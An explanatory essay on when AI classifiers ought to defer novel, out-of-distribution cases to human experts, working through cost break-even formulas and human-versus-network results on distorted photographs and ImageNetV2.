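# Do human experts outperform AI models on novel inputs by enough to justify handing them over?

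## The rule of sending novel cases to a person, and what it assumes

Many AI systems sort cases into categories, for example by deciding whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or whether a comment breaks a forum's rules. By default, such a system answers every time, even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. Engineers therefore often add deferral, which means that the system hands some cases to a person instead of deciding them itself. Researchers call an input novel, or out-of-distribution, if its kind was absent from the training data or very rare there. In novelty-triggered deferral, the system scores how unlike the training data each input is and uses that score to decide which cases to hand over. This is most appealing where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine. It assumes that the expert does better than the model on these particular cases, and by enough to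 justify the expert's time.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, describes the usual method. A separate program learns what the training data look like, for instance by fitting a boundary around them or by estimating how densely they fill each region of the space of possible inputs. It then scores each new case, giving higher scores to cases farther from the training data. The model answers cases that score below a threshold, and those above it go to the expert. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) first uses a similar program to detect novel cases, then a second component to divide the remaining, familiar-looking cases between model and person.

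The separate detector is needed because a model's own confidence is a poor guide to novelty. Most classifiers learn how the answer depends on the input, but not which inputs are common. Their confidence can drop when an input is ambiguous, meaning that many similar training cases had conflicting answers, but it may not drop when an input is unlike anything in the training data.

### When handing over pays

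The comparison of losses behind deferral goes back to the automatic reading of printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used statistical decision theory to read smudged and noisy print by weighting each consequence of a decision and minimising the expected loss. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimal rule for declining to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state the modern version in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*: the machine abstains whenever the expected loss of its best answer exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for abstaining, the machine should answer only when its best answer is at least 90% likely to be correct.

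That fixed cost has to cover everything that happens after the machine abstains. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of further medical tests and routing a caller to a customer representative. When the next step is a human judgement, a constant doesn't describe the cost well, because the human is wrong more often on some cases than on others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore let the cost of deferring vary with the case. In their simplest version, it is just the expert's error, and they note that a cost for consulting the expert can be added.

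The condition for a whole group of flagged cases follows in a few lines. Let *m* be the model's error rate on the flagged cases and *h* the expert's error rate on the same cases. Let every error cost *L* and every hand-over cost *k*. Keeping a case with the model costs *mL* on average. Handing it over costs *hL* + *k*. Handing over is cheaper when

*m* − *h* > *k* / *L*

The left side is the human advantage, which is the model's error rate minus the expert's. The right side is the break-even advantage, at which the errors avoided just offset the cost of handing over. If some errors are worse than others, expected losses replace the error rates, so the model's expected loss minus the expert's must exceed the cost of handing over. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, also allow a charge for using the model, in which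 case *k* is the difference between the two charges.

Gao and colleagues give a small real example of the break-even point, on familiar cases. Crowd workers and an algorithm labelled sentences from biomedical journals, earning one point for each correct label. On a test set of about 300 sentences, the workers scored 250.3 and the algorithm 231.2. Deducting 0.05 points per human decision left the workers ahead at 235.3, but deducting 0.1 put them behind at 220.3. The two would have tied at a deduction of about 0.064, which is the workers' original lead of 19.1 points divided by the number of sentences.

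For familiar cases, a designer can estimate both error rates from past records and apply the condition case by case. This doesn't work for novel cases because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the component that predicts whether the person will do better is itself a learned model and has to extrapolate just as the classifier does. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows a related weakness in Chow's rule, which stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors. Novelty-triggered deferral avoids case-by-case estimates by sending every case above the novelty threshold to a person, so its benefit depends on how much people outperform the model on average across those cases.

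### An example with 1,000 flagged cases

The figures here are invented. An error costs $400 and an expert's judgement costs $20, so handing a case over breaks even when the expert's error rate is 5 percentage points (20/400) lower than the model's. On familiar cases the model errs 5% of the time and the expert 8%, so there is no reason to hand those over. The table shows three possible outcomes for 1,000 cases that the detector flags as novel.

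| Version | Model's errors | Expert's errors | Human advantage | Effect of handing over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The model gets much worse, the expert slightly | 300 (30%) | 120 (12%) | +18 points | saves $52,000 |
| B. Both get much worse | 300 (30%) | 320 (32%) | −2 points | loses $28,000 |
| C. Both get slightly worse | 100 (10%) | 120 (12%) | −2 points | loses $28,000 |

Only version A justifies deferral. The expert's work there costs $20,000 and prevents 180 errors that would have cost $72,000. In version B the model's error rate rises sixfold, exactly as in A, so a team that measured only the model would recommend the same policy for both. In version C the model's error rate doubles, which would give its owners good reason to worry, but the model still judges these cases better than the expert does.

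False alarms can turn the expert's advantage into a net loss even in version A. Suppose the expert is 18 points better than the model on truly novel cases, but the detector also flags some familiar cases, on which the expert is 3 points worse. If a share *p* of the flagged cases is truly novel, the expert's average advantage is 18*p* − 3(1 − *p*). This exceeds the 5 points needed to break even only when *p* is above 8/21, or about 38%.

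*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports an earlier suggestion that people and AI are more likely to complement each other on out-of-distribution examples because the AI performs worse there. This reasoning infers from the model getting worse that people will help, and that inference fails in version B.

Theory can take the same step without argument. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a stream that mixes familiar and novel inputs. It rejects an input *x* when the score

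*r*(*x*) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · *g*(*x*)

exceeds the cost of rejecting a familiar input. Here *r*(*x*) is the model's expected loss if the input is familiar, π is the share of novel inputs in the stream, and *g*(*x*) is how much likelier the input is among novel cases than among familiar ones. The loss from predicting on a novel input is ε₂, and the loss from rejecting it is ε₃. The authors assume that ε₂ is larger. Set the two equal and the novelty term vanishes, so the weight that a novelty score deserves depends on a difference that the theory takes as given. When a person handles the rejected inputs, ε₃ includes that person's mistakes.

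An experiment can also build in this assumption. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a deferral method by adding noise to the pictures the model receives, "to make expert consultation meaningful", and takes its experts' answers from an existing collection of human labels for the clean pictures. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it doesn't measure how well people read noisy pictures.

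### Four kinds of novelty

A novelty score is a single number that very different events can raise. Hendrickx and colleagues list situations accidentally left out of the training set, inputs designed to deceive the model, broken sensors and gradual drift in the data. For choosing who should decide a case, it is more useful to sort cases by what has changed: the quality of the input, its origin, the set of possible answers, or only how often such cases occur.

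Corruption degrades the input, for example through blur or noise, without changing the right answer. The expert usually sees the same degraded image as the model. If blur has removed the detail needed for the diagnosis, neither can use it, and version B is plausible. If noise disrupts the model's calculations but leaves the shape visible, version A is more likely. The human advantage may therefore depend on the type and strength of the corruption, and a result for mild noise may not hold for heavy blur.

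In a domain shift, the data come from a different source than the training data, such as another hospital, camera or population. A new scanner can alter image features that the model relied on but a radiologist never uses, in which case the radiologist should lose little accuracy. A new population is harder for the radiologist, whose sense of what is normal and common also depends on the populations they have seen. Work on deferral does not always separate domain shift from corruption. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) treats both as out-of-distribution data, covering artificial blur and noise as well as retinal photographs from a camera not used in training.

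A case belongs to an unknown class when its right answer is not among the answers the model can give. Franc and colleagues define all their novel inputs this way. A model that must choose from its list gets every such case wrong, so an expert who is right on only one in five has an advantage of 20 percentage points, four times the break-even figure in the example. The benefit still depends on the detector finding these cases and the expert thinking of an answer outside the usual list.

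In a rare case, the correct answer is on the model's list, but the training data held few or no examples of it. Clinicians lack examples too. Most have never seen a disease that appears only twice in 100,000 training images, so any advantage they have must come from reading, teaching or reasoning. Different kinds of novelty can also combine, as when a rare disease appears in a blurred photograph from a new clinic, and a high novelty score doesn't show which kind caused it.

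### How researchers measure the human advantage

In medicine, much of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases whose true diagnoses the investigators already know. If the model judges the same cases, the human advantage is the clinicians' accuracy minus the model's. Comparing the model's accuracy on novel cases with clinicians' accuracy on ordinary ones would not measure that advantage.

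Reader studies often report sensitivity and specificity instead of a single error rate. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears. Converting them into an error rate requires knowing how common the disease is, which can change how the expert and the model compare. Suppose an expert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. On a test set in which half the patients are ill, both err on 15% of cases. In a clinic where 1% are ill, the expert errs on 10.1% and the model on 19.9%. The model is still the better choice in that clinic if a missed disease is more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

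An expert's accuracy also varies over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, observe that most work on deferral treats the expert's reliability as fixed. They cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. This means the share of healthy cases that readers wrongly flagged rose from about 17% to 28%, with no change of hospital, camera or disease. A measured human advantage applies to particular people under particular conditions, and a small one may disappear within a morning.

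### Why people might do better

The usual reasons for expecting experts to outperform models on novel cases are plausible, but each could be wrong. One is that experts understand causes. A physician knows why fluid in the lung makes an X-ray whiter and can reason from this when the image looks odd, whereas a model may have learned only that certain patterns occur together. If this explanation is right, experts should lose little accuracy when an image looks different but the anatomy is still visible.

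People may also do better on novel inputs because they have wider experience. A person has spent decades looking at things in poor light and at strange angles, so an input that is new to the model may be familiar to them. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) hypothesizes that people "might be robust against distribution shift". If experience is the reason, the human advantage should be large for everyday objects and smaller for images that only specialists see and for diseases that hardly anyone has seen.

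People can also seek more information. Charusaie and colleagues give the example of a clinician who can open the patient's medical records while the AI has only the X-ray. This advantage comes more from the clinician's access to information than from human judgement. It disappears if a reader study shows clinicians only the image, or if a designer connects the model to the records.

Gao and colleagues argue in general terms that human reasoning adapts to new instances, citing earlier findings on young children's recognition of images and on the pricing of unusual quotes. They concede that the algorithm may outperform the person on some novel cases, especially those close to the training data. To address this, they propose adjusting the novelty detector after deployment, choosing the setting that earns the highest total reward on a small set of new cases. This requires records of how well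 people did on those cases.

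## Distorted photographs: laboratory tests from 2018 to 2026

If wide experience protects against novelty, people should have their best chance of beating a model on photographs of everyday objects. A twenty-year-old has seen dogs, chairs and boats in fog, in mirrors and through dirty windows. Since 2018, vision researchers based mainly in Tübingen have run the same kind of test three times, each time with better networks. They ask people and networks to name the object in a picture, and most of the pictures are corruptions, meaning photographs degraded without changing what they show. People did much better at first, but by 2021 the best networks had passed them on most of the degradations.

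### How the contest works

People and networks choose from the same 16 categories. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) used everyday ones such as dog, chair, clock and airplane. The pictures came from ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs commonly used to train and test image classifiers. ImageNet's usual list has 1,000 classes, including over a hundred breeds of dog, and few people could name them all. The networks still chose among all 1,000, and the researchers added up the probabilities within each of the 16 categories. The category with the highest total counted as the network's answer.

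Each participant sat in a dark room, facing a small square in the middle of a screen. After 300 milliseconds, a picture replaced the square for 200 milliseconds, and then a patch of visual noise covered the picture for another 200. Sixteen icons then appeared, and the participant had 1.5 seconds to click on one. Participants failed to click on only about 2% of trials, which were counted as errors.

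The researchers showed the images briefly because the networks they tested pass information in one direction, from the pixels to the answer, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones. A short exposure followed by noise limits that feedback and makes the two systems easier to compare. This design suits a study of how vision works, but it suits a study of deferral much less well, because an expert who is handed a difficult case has more than a fifth of a second to look at it.

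Most of the distortions are applied at several strengths. Contrast, for example, falls from 100% to 1% in eight steps. This makes it possible to see where each observer's accuracy starts to drop and how quickly it approaches 6.25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 16 categories.

### 2018: people ahead on nearly everything

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 human trials on twelve types of image degradation, with three to six people in each experiment. The degradations included blur, random noise, low contrast, rotation, several ways of scrambling an image's structure, and high-pass filtering, which is the reverse of blur and keeps only the fine detail. The researchers compared these participants with three well-known networks, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

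People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were more robust to every other distortion. Their lead was small for low contrast and for two manipulations of the image's frequency content, and larger for noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and the three scrambling methods. The networks' errors were also skewed towards certain categories. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost every picture, while people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories.

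This resembles version A of the earlier invented example, in which the model gets much worse and the person only slightly. It also fits the idea that human vision generalises beyond what a person has already seen. According to the paper, people can recognise objects through their first shower of confetti at a carnival, and many of the exact manipulations used in the laboratory were new to everyone.

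The second half of the study complicates the case for handing such pictures to a person. The researchers trained new networks from scratch on degraded photographs, one type of degradation per network. Each network beat people by a large margin on the type it had trained on, but the skill did not carry over to other types. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, in which every pixel shifts by a random amount, although the two look much alike to a person. Even networks trained on eight kinds of image scored only 11% to 14% on whichever of these two noises was left out of their training, while a network trained only on that noise exceeded 70%.

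So the human advantage in 2018 was limited to distortions that the models' designers had not foreseen. If a factory's engineers know that their camera produces a particular kind of noise, these results favour adding that noise to the training data over hiring someone to look at the noisy pictures. The researchers thought that training on distortions could never solve the whole problem, because the number of possible distortions is unlimited. That is a good argument against adding distortions one at a time, but it left open whether training on a far larger and more varied collection of pictures might work.

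### 2021: larger training sets close most of the gap

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the comparison with 52 networks. Some had trained on about a million pictures and others on nearly a billion. They collected 85,120 trials from 90 human observers on 17 sets of pictures. Twelve sets used the degradations from 2018. The other five changed the style more drastically, for instance by reducing images to sketches or silhouettes.

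The most accurate network, Noisy Student, averaged 82.9% over the 17 sets after training on 300 million images. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, averaged 73.3% after training on 14 million images. Both scores were above the human average. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on about a million images, averaged 55.9%. The amount of training data made the largest difference, and even standard designs became far more robust when they trained on more images.

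These averages exclude undistorted pictures and any level of distortion at which people scored below 20%. If anything, this favors people, because they could hardly have outscored the models on the excluded pictures.

People kept their lead on five sets: blurred pictures, sketches, silhouettes, pictures reduced to their edges, and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Fine texture is missing or misleading in all five, so overall shape is the only reliable clue to the object. People may have kept their lead because they relied on shape more consistently than the networks did. The cue-conflict set is weaker evidence than the blurred one because scoring it requires deciding beforehand whether shape or texture determines the correct answer.

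### LAION-C: distortions invented to be new

Blurry and noisy photographs may not be novel to modern networks. ImageNet-C, the standard collection of corrupted photographs, dates from 2019 and works as a test of novel inputs only if the network was trained on clean pictures. Many networks now train on hundreds of millions of images gathered from the web, where blurry, noisy and badly compressed photographs are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) searched LAION, a public collection of such images, and easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. A network may therefore score well on blurry pictures only because its training data contained them. The same doubt applies to some of the 2021 results. Geirhos and colleagues conceded that CLIP's 400 million training images probably included many greyscale and low-contrast pictures.

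Li and colleagues responded by inventing six distortions so artificial that they should hardly ever occur on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another small photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent, coloured strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
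- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each comes in five strengths. At the strongest level, the stickers and the shapes hide more than 90% of the object.

The claim that these pictures are new to the networks is based on two measurements. The first is distance from the LAION photographs, calculated using a network's internal description of images. It was about 70 for the new set, against about 40 for ImageNet-C. The second is the networks' performance, which was much worse on the new set. This second argument is a little circular if the aim is to learn how networks cope with novelty, because it treats poor performance as a sign of novelty. The distance measurement doesn't have that weakness, and together with the strangeness of the pictures it makes the claim fairly convincing.

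Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, over twelve times as long as in the earlier experiments, and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. Each student judged 300 pictures with one distortion and 300 with another, so about six people judged each type of distortion. They had practised on other distortions. They earned a bonus for any block of 60 pictures in which they got more than 90% correct.

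The paper's main comparison is between the best human observer and the best network for each distortion. The two sides are roughly level on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, and people beat every network at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. Networks are far ahead on the other three distortions. But a deferral system sends cases to whoever is on duty, and its owner has to pick one network before knowing what will arrive. The average human scores, given in an appendix, are therefore more useful. The table compares them with the scores of three individual networks. ResNet-50 is an older design, trained here only on ImageNet, GPT-4o is a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, and EVA-02 is one of the two strongest image classifiers in the study.

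| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | EVA-02 | Average person minus EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 28.0% | 42.8% | 53.6% | −2.8 points |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 20.8% | 65.1% | 78.2% | −7.2 points |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 18.8% | 45.4% | 58.2% | −14.6 points |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 36.5% | 40.6% | −11.5 points |
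| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 21.2% | 54.2% | 76.4% | −42.1 points |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 23.4% | 80.1% | 93.6% | −40.5 points |
| Mean of the six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 19.9% | 54.1% | 66.8% | −19.8 points |

Only the best observers match EVA-02 on the first three distortions, and the average person trails it on all six. If an error costs $400 and a human judgement costs $20, as in the earlier example, handing over is justified only when the human advantage is at least 5 points. Against ResNet-50, the human advantage exceeds that threshold on every distortion, by between 13 and 50 points. Against GPT-4o, it does so only on Mosaic and Glitched. Against EVA-02, it never reaches the threshold, even with the best observer for each distortion. The people and the pictures are the same in all three comparisons, so a human advantage measured against one model is a poor guide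 to the advantage over its successor.

There are two reasons to discount the largest gaps. The paper suggests that networks may use whatever background is visible between the stickers, such as a strip of water that hints at a boat, which helps only when objects appear in their usual surroundings. It also suggests that some networks benefit from masked image modelling, in which a network is trained to fill in missing parts of a picture. EVA-02 was trained this way, so although the shapes and stickers may be new to it as patterns, recovering a picture from fragments is close to what it was trained to do.

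The mean of the six also depends on which distortions the researchers chose. They wanted some that would challenge human perception, whereas earlier collections had tended to favour what people do well. A set of blurred pictures and sketches would have been more favourable to people. An engineer can't learn much about a particular camera from either average, and the scores for the distortion closest to the camera's actual faults are a better guide.

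The researchers also took another large network, which scored 19.4% on the strongest Vertical Lines images, and trained it further on photographs with the six distortions. Its score at that level rose to 90.0%. The lines had evidently left enough of the image to identify the object, but neither people nor ordinary networks were making full use of it. As in 2018, training the network on the distortion works better than handing the images to a person, provided the team can foresee the distortion.

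### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether two observers fail on the same pictures. If they fail on different ones, a person can correct some of a model's errors without being more accurate overall. Researchers measure this with error consistency. Let *p*ₘ be the model's accuracy and *p*ₕ the person's, and let *p*(obs) be the share of pictures on which they are either both right or both wrong. If their errors were unrelated, that share would be

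*p*(exp) = *p*ₘ*p*ₕ + (1 − *p*ₘ)(1 − *p*ₕ)

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

κ = (*p*(obs) − *p*(exp)) / (1 − *p*(exp))

It equals 1 when both fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 when their errors overlap no more than chance would predict. The correction is necessary because accurate observers agree on most pictures anyway. Geirhos and colleagues note that two observers who are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of pictures even if they never fail on the same one.

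Suppose a model and a person each judge 100 degraded pictures, with these invented results:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 55 | 15 |
| Model wrong | 15 | 15 |

The person and the model are each 70% accurate. They are both right or both wrong on 70 of the 100 pictures, so *p*(obs) is 0.70. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so κ is 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. The person is right on 15 of the 30 pictures the model gets wrong. In general, when both have the same accuracy *a*, the person is right on a share *a*(1 − κ) of the model's errors.

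A κ of 0.29 is close to the highest value between people and any network in the 2021 study, which was 0.28, for CLIP. ResNet-50 scored 0.21. Noisy Student, the most accurate network, scored only 0.17, so its greater accuracy had not made its errors more like people's. The same was broadly true of the 2025 networks, none of which scored above about 0.45.

Networks' errors overlap far more with each other's than with people's. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were trained on the same data, had an error consistency (κ) of between 0.56 and 0.74 on the five sets with drastic style changes. If two networks were each 70% accurate and had a κ of 0.7, the second would be right on only 21% of the first one's errors, compared with 50% for the person in the example. This is a reason to consult a person instead of another similar network, even if the person is no more accurate.

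The argument doesn't justify handing pictures to a person because they are unusual. If the system hands over all 100 pictures in the example, the person corrects 15 of the model's 30 errors but makes 15 new ones, so the total stays at 30. To reduce errors, the system has to find the pictures that the person gets right and the model gets wrong, and a score of how unusual a picture is may not separate them from the rest.

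Handing over every strange picture becomes a worse choice as the model improves. In the LAION-C table, mean accuracy is 66.8% for EVA-02 and 47.0% for an average person. Assuming a κ of 0.3, for every 100 pictures handed over, the person would correct about 8 of the model's errors and introduce about 28 new ones.

Someone could compare both answers and send disagreements to a third judge. In the first example, that judge would see 30 pictures and, if always right, would cut the errors from 30 to 15. This would improve accuracy but save no human time, because the first person would already have looked at all 100 pictures.

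### Grading novelty by how hard people find it

All of these studies grade distortions by settings such as the width of a blur filter. These settings can't be compared across types of distortion, so they don't show whether a blur of 7 pixels is harsher than a contrast of 10%. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) proposed a common scale based on how far each distortion lowers human accuracy. They reanalysed the human answers from 14 of the 17 sets collected in 2021 and compared them with those of 31 networks.

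The score is based on ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is a person's accuracy. This conversion spreads out values close to 100%. The score is the average converted accuracy of the people who saw a given distortion at a given strength, minus the average for undistorted pictures, divided by the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. The undistorted average was 2.14, equivalent to about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that brought everyone down to 70% correct, or 0.85 on the converted scale, would score (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −4.6.

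When the researchers fitted a statistical model to the scores, the distortions fell into four groups. Pictures in the mildest group were barely harder to recognize than clean ones, and networks usually beat people on them. In the second group, called near-OOD (out-of-distribution), accuracy dropped moderately and people still agreed well about which pictures were difficult. In the third, called far-OOD, recognition became much harder. People were often ahead of networks on blurred pictures in this group, but the ranking of people and networks changed little for high-pass filtering and low contrast. In the fourth group, people were guessing.

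This last group matters for novelty-triggered deferral because a picture may get a very high novelty score when distortion has destroyed it, and an expert, like the model, can then only guess. If blur is typical, the human advantage is small or negative for mild distortion, grows as the distortion gets stronger, and disappears once the picture is unrecognisable. A system would then do best to hand over pictures in the middle of this range and to reject the worst ones or ask for replacements. This inference goes beyond the experiments and rests mostly on blur, since humans did not regain a comparable advantage under high-pass filtering or low contrast.

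The study also found that the kind of network matters. Convolutional networks, the older design that includes ResNet and VGG, made errors with almost no relation to human ones under strong blur and strong noise. Networks trained on pictures together with text were the most consistently human-like across the near and far groups. No network's errors came close to matching human errors as well as people's errors matched each other. Because two people share many of their mistakes, a second human reviewer on a panel adds less new information than the first.

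Xu and colleagues' scale is based on people's accuracy on pictures with known answers, so an operator can't compute it for a new picture. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and most conditions had four people. If they had longer to look, a distortion in the guessing group might move to a milder one.

### From students at a screen to experts with time

None of these experiments tested the specialists a deferral system would normally consult. The observers in 2018 and 2025 were students, and those in 2021 received ten euros an hour or course credit. This hardly matters for photographs of dogs and chairs, which students have about as much experience recognizing as anyone, but it matters a great deal when applying the results to medicine. A radiologist has decades of practice recognizing everyday objects in poor visibility and much less with unusual X-rays, so the human lead on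 blurred objects could shrink for blurred scans. Specialist training might equally preserve that lead by teaching the reader which coarse features to rely on, and tests with object photographs can't show which effect is stronger.

Human scores under the 200-millisecond viewing limit almost certainly understate what people can do, and Geirhos and colleagues say that more time might raise them. Li and colleagues allowed 2.5 seconds, and the average person still finished 42 points behind EVA-02 on Geometric Shapes, so a few extra seconds evidently don't make up for a mostly hidden object. We can't tell from this comparison how much the extra time helped, because the two studies also used different distortions, pictures and networks. A proper test would show the same pictures for different lengths of time. Experiments on objects in unusual positions have included unlimited viewing.

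Giving experts more time also costs more. At the 2025 study's base rate of 12 euros an hour, a judgement lasting 4.5 seconds costs about 1.5 cents. If an error costs one euro, handing over is worthwhile once the human advantage exceeds 1.5 percentage points. A specialist who spends five minutes at 120 euros an hour costs 10 euros, which no advantage could justify unless an error costs more than 10 euros. If an error costs 100 euros, the specialist would need to be 10 points better than the model. More time raises both the expert's accuracy and the advantage needed to break even, and the laboratory results don't show which rises faster.

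The task left out some of what an expert can do. Every picture belonged to one of the 16 categories offered, so the test could not show whether people would notice that the right answer was missing. Participants also could not enlarge the image, ask where it came from or look at a second photograph. An expert's most useful response to a blurred picture may be to ask for a sharper one, but a much cheaper rule that detects blur could do the same.

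Laboratory conditions also favor people in one respect, because researchers can exclude tired observers. The 2025 researchers excluded a twentieth observer who reported extreme tiredness, but a hospital can't remove its tired readers from the results. In the mammography figures cited earlier, specificity fell by 11 points over a morning, which suggests that ordinary variation in attention could have a larger effect than several of the differences in the table. In the closest test with trained specialists, radiologists read mammograms that researchers had filtered to remove detail.

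## New photographs and objects in unusual positions

A clear photograph can still differ from a model's training data because someone took it in a later year or because it shows an object from an unusual angle, such as a chair from underneath. Researchers have tested people and models on both kinds of picture, and people lost much less accuracy than most of the models. Whether people were the better choice depended on the model and, for the unusual angles, on how long people could look at the picture.

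### Five people learn a thousand categories

In 2019, four machine-learning researchers built ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet classifiers, by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Even the best models scored about 11 points lower on it than on the original test set. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) examined whether people would lose accuracy too. The research team, which included all four creators of ImageNetV2, tested five of its own members on the full list of 1,000 categories.

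The five people trained for two months on 3,000 pictures from the original collection and none from ImageNetV2. They practised the hardest groups, such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays, with immediate feedback, and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. Each person then labelled 2,000 pictures over four weeks, half from the original collection and half from ImageNetV2, in random order. While labelling, they could consult their 400-page guide to telling similar categories apart and 100 example pictures per category.

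About a fifth of ImageNet pictures have more than one right answer. A picture of a desk, for example, may also show a keyboard and a mug, so the researchers accepted any valid label from both people and models. The table compares everyone with FixRes, the study's best model, which was trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

| | Original set | New set | Loss | Lead over FixRes, original | Lead over FixRes, new |
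|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 | | |
| AdvProp (another network) | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 | −3.6 | +1.5 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 | −0.8 | +4.3 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 | +0.7 | +7.1 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 | +0.2 | +5.2 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.8 | +1.8 | +6.9 |
| Average person | 95.2% | 94.6% | 0.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |

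The average person matched FixRes on the original pictures and beat it by 5 points on the new ones, which just reaches the break-even advantage used in the earlier examples. Each score is uncertain by about 2 points, so Person A's lead on the new pictures could be due to chance, but the leads of C, D and E are too large for that. A, B and C had helped to label the test pictures months earlier and might have remembered some, but D and E had never seen them and did just as well. The scoring may favour people slightly, because the same five people decided which answers were valid. They mixed models' answers in with their own to limit this.

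A novelty detector might not have helped here. The new pictures come from the same website as the old ones and look much like them, so the detector could easily rate them as familiar and pass them to the model, even though people had gained an advantage on them.

### Losing less and scoring higher

It is tempting to read the "Loss" column as the answer to whether people should take over. It is only part of it, because the lead after a shift also depends on the lead before:

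lead on new pictures = lead on old pictures + (model's loss − person's loss)

Persons A and B each lost 0.8 points, but B had started from a higher score, so B's lead over FixRes on the new pictures was almost three times A's. Among the models, AdvProp lost less than FixRes but still scored lower because it had started from a lower score.

A more extreme case comes from Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, who gave general-purpose models the list of ImageNet categories and asked them to classify pictures from both sets. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 74.8% on the original set to 75.8% on the new one, so it lost nothing at all. Model Soups, a specialised classifier, fell from 90.9% to 84.2%. Anyone choosing by robustness would pick Gemini and make about half as many errors again on the new pictures. (These scores accept only one label per picture,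 so they can't be set beside the human ones.)

The human lead also varied with the subject of the picture. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the five people averaged 97.9% on the new set, against 89.1% for FixRes. Since the sample was balanced across categories, the overall scores imply that people and FixRes were about equal on the remaining categories, mostly animals, at roughly 90%. All five people failed on the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. After two months of study, people matched the model on the categories they had had to learn, and their lead came from objects they had handled all their lives. This fits the explanation from experience and gives some reason to doubt that specialist training alone produces robustness.

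### What newer models have done to the lead

FixRes is now an old model. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) rescored Person E, the best of the five people, on the 1,000 original pictures with improved labels, and compared the result with the score of a version of Model Soups. The model scored 98.6% and the person 97.4%. On objects alone, the person still had a negligible lead, 99.0% to 98.8%.

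They did not repeat the human comparison on ImageNetV2, and the answer there depends on how much accuracy a modern classifier loses. If it loses about as much as FixRes did, Model Soups would score about 93% on the new set, roughly 2 points below the average person.

Most of the loss may instead come from the labels. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 networks on both sets. When only one label per picture counted as correct, every network lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, by roughly 6 to 14 points. But 78 of them lost less than 1 point when any valid label counted. If Model Soups is like those 78, it would score about 98% on the new pictures and beat all five people.

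The more flattering figure is open to doubt because Anzaku and colleagues used labels from two different projects, which give more than one valid answer to about 48% of the new pictures but only 16% of the old ones. More accepted answers make a test easier. Shankar's team labelled both sets in the same way and still found losses of 5 to 8 points. But they tested older networks, and Vasudevan and colleagues found that 47 of 100 apparent errors by another large model on ImageNetV2 were correct or had faulty labels. The true loss is probably in between. Under either assumption, the average person's lead over Model Soups is less than 5 points, so the case for handing over such pictures is much weaker than it was in 2020.

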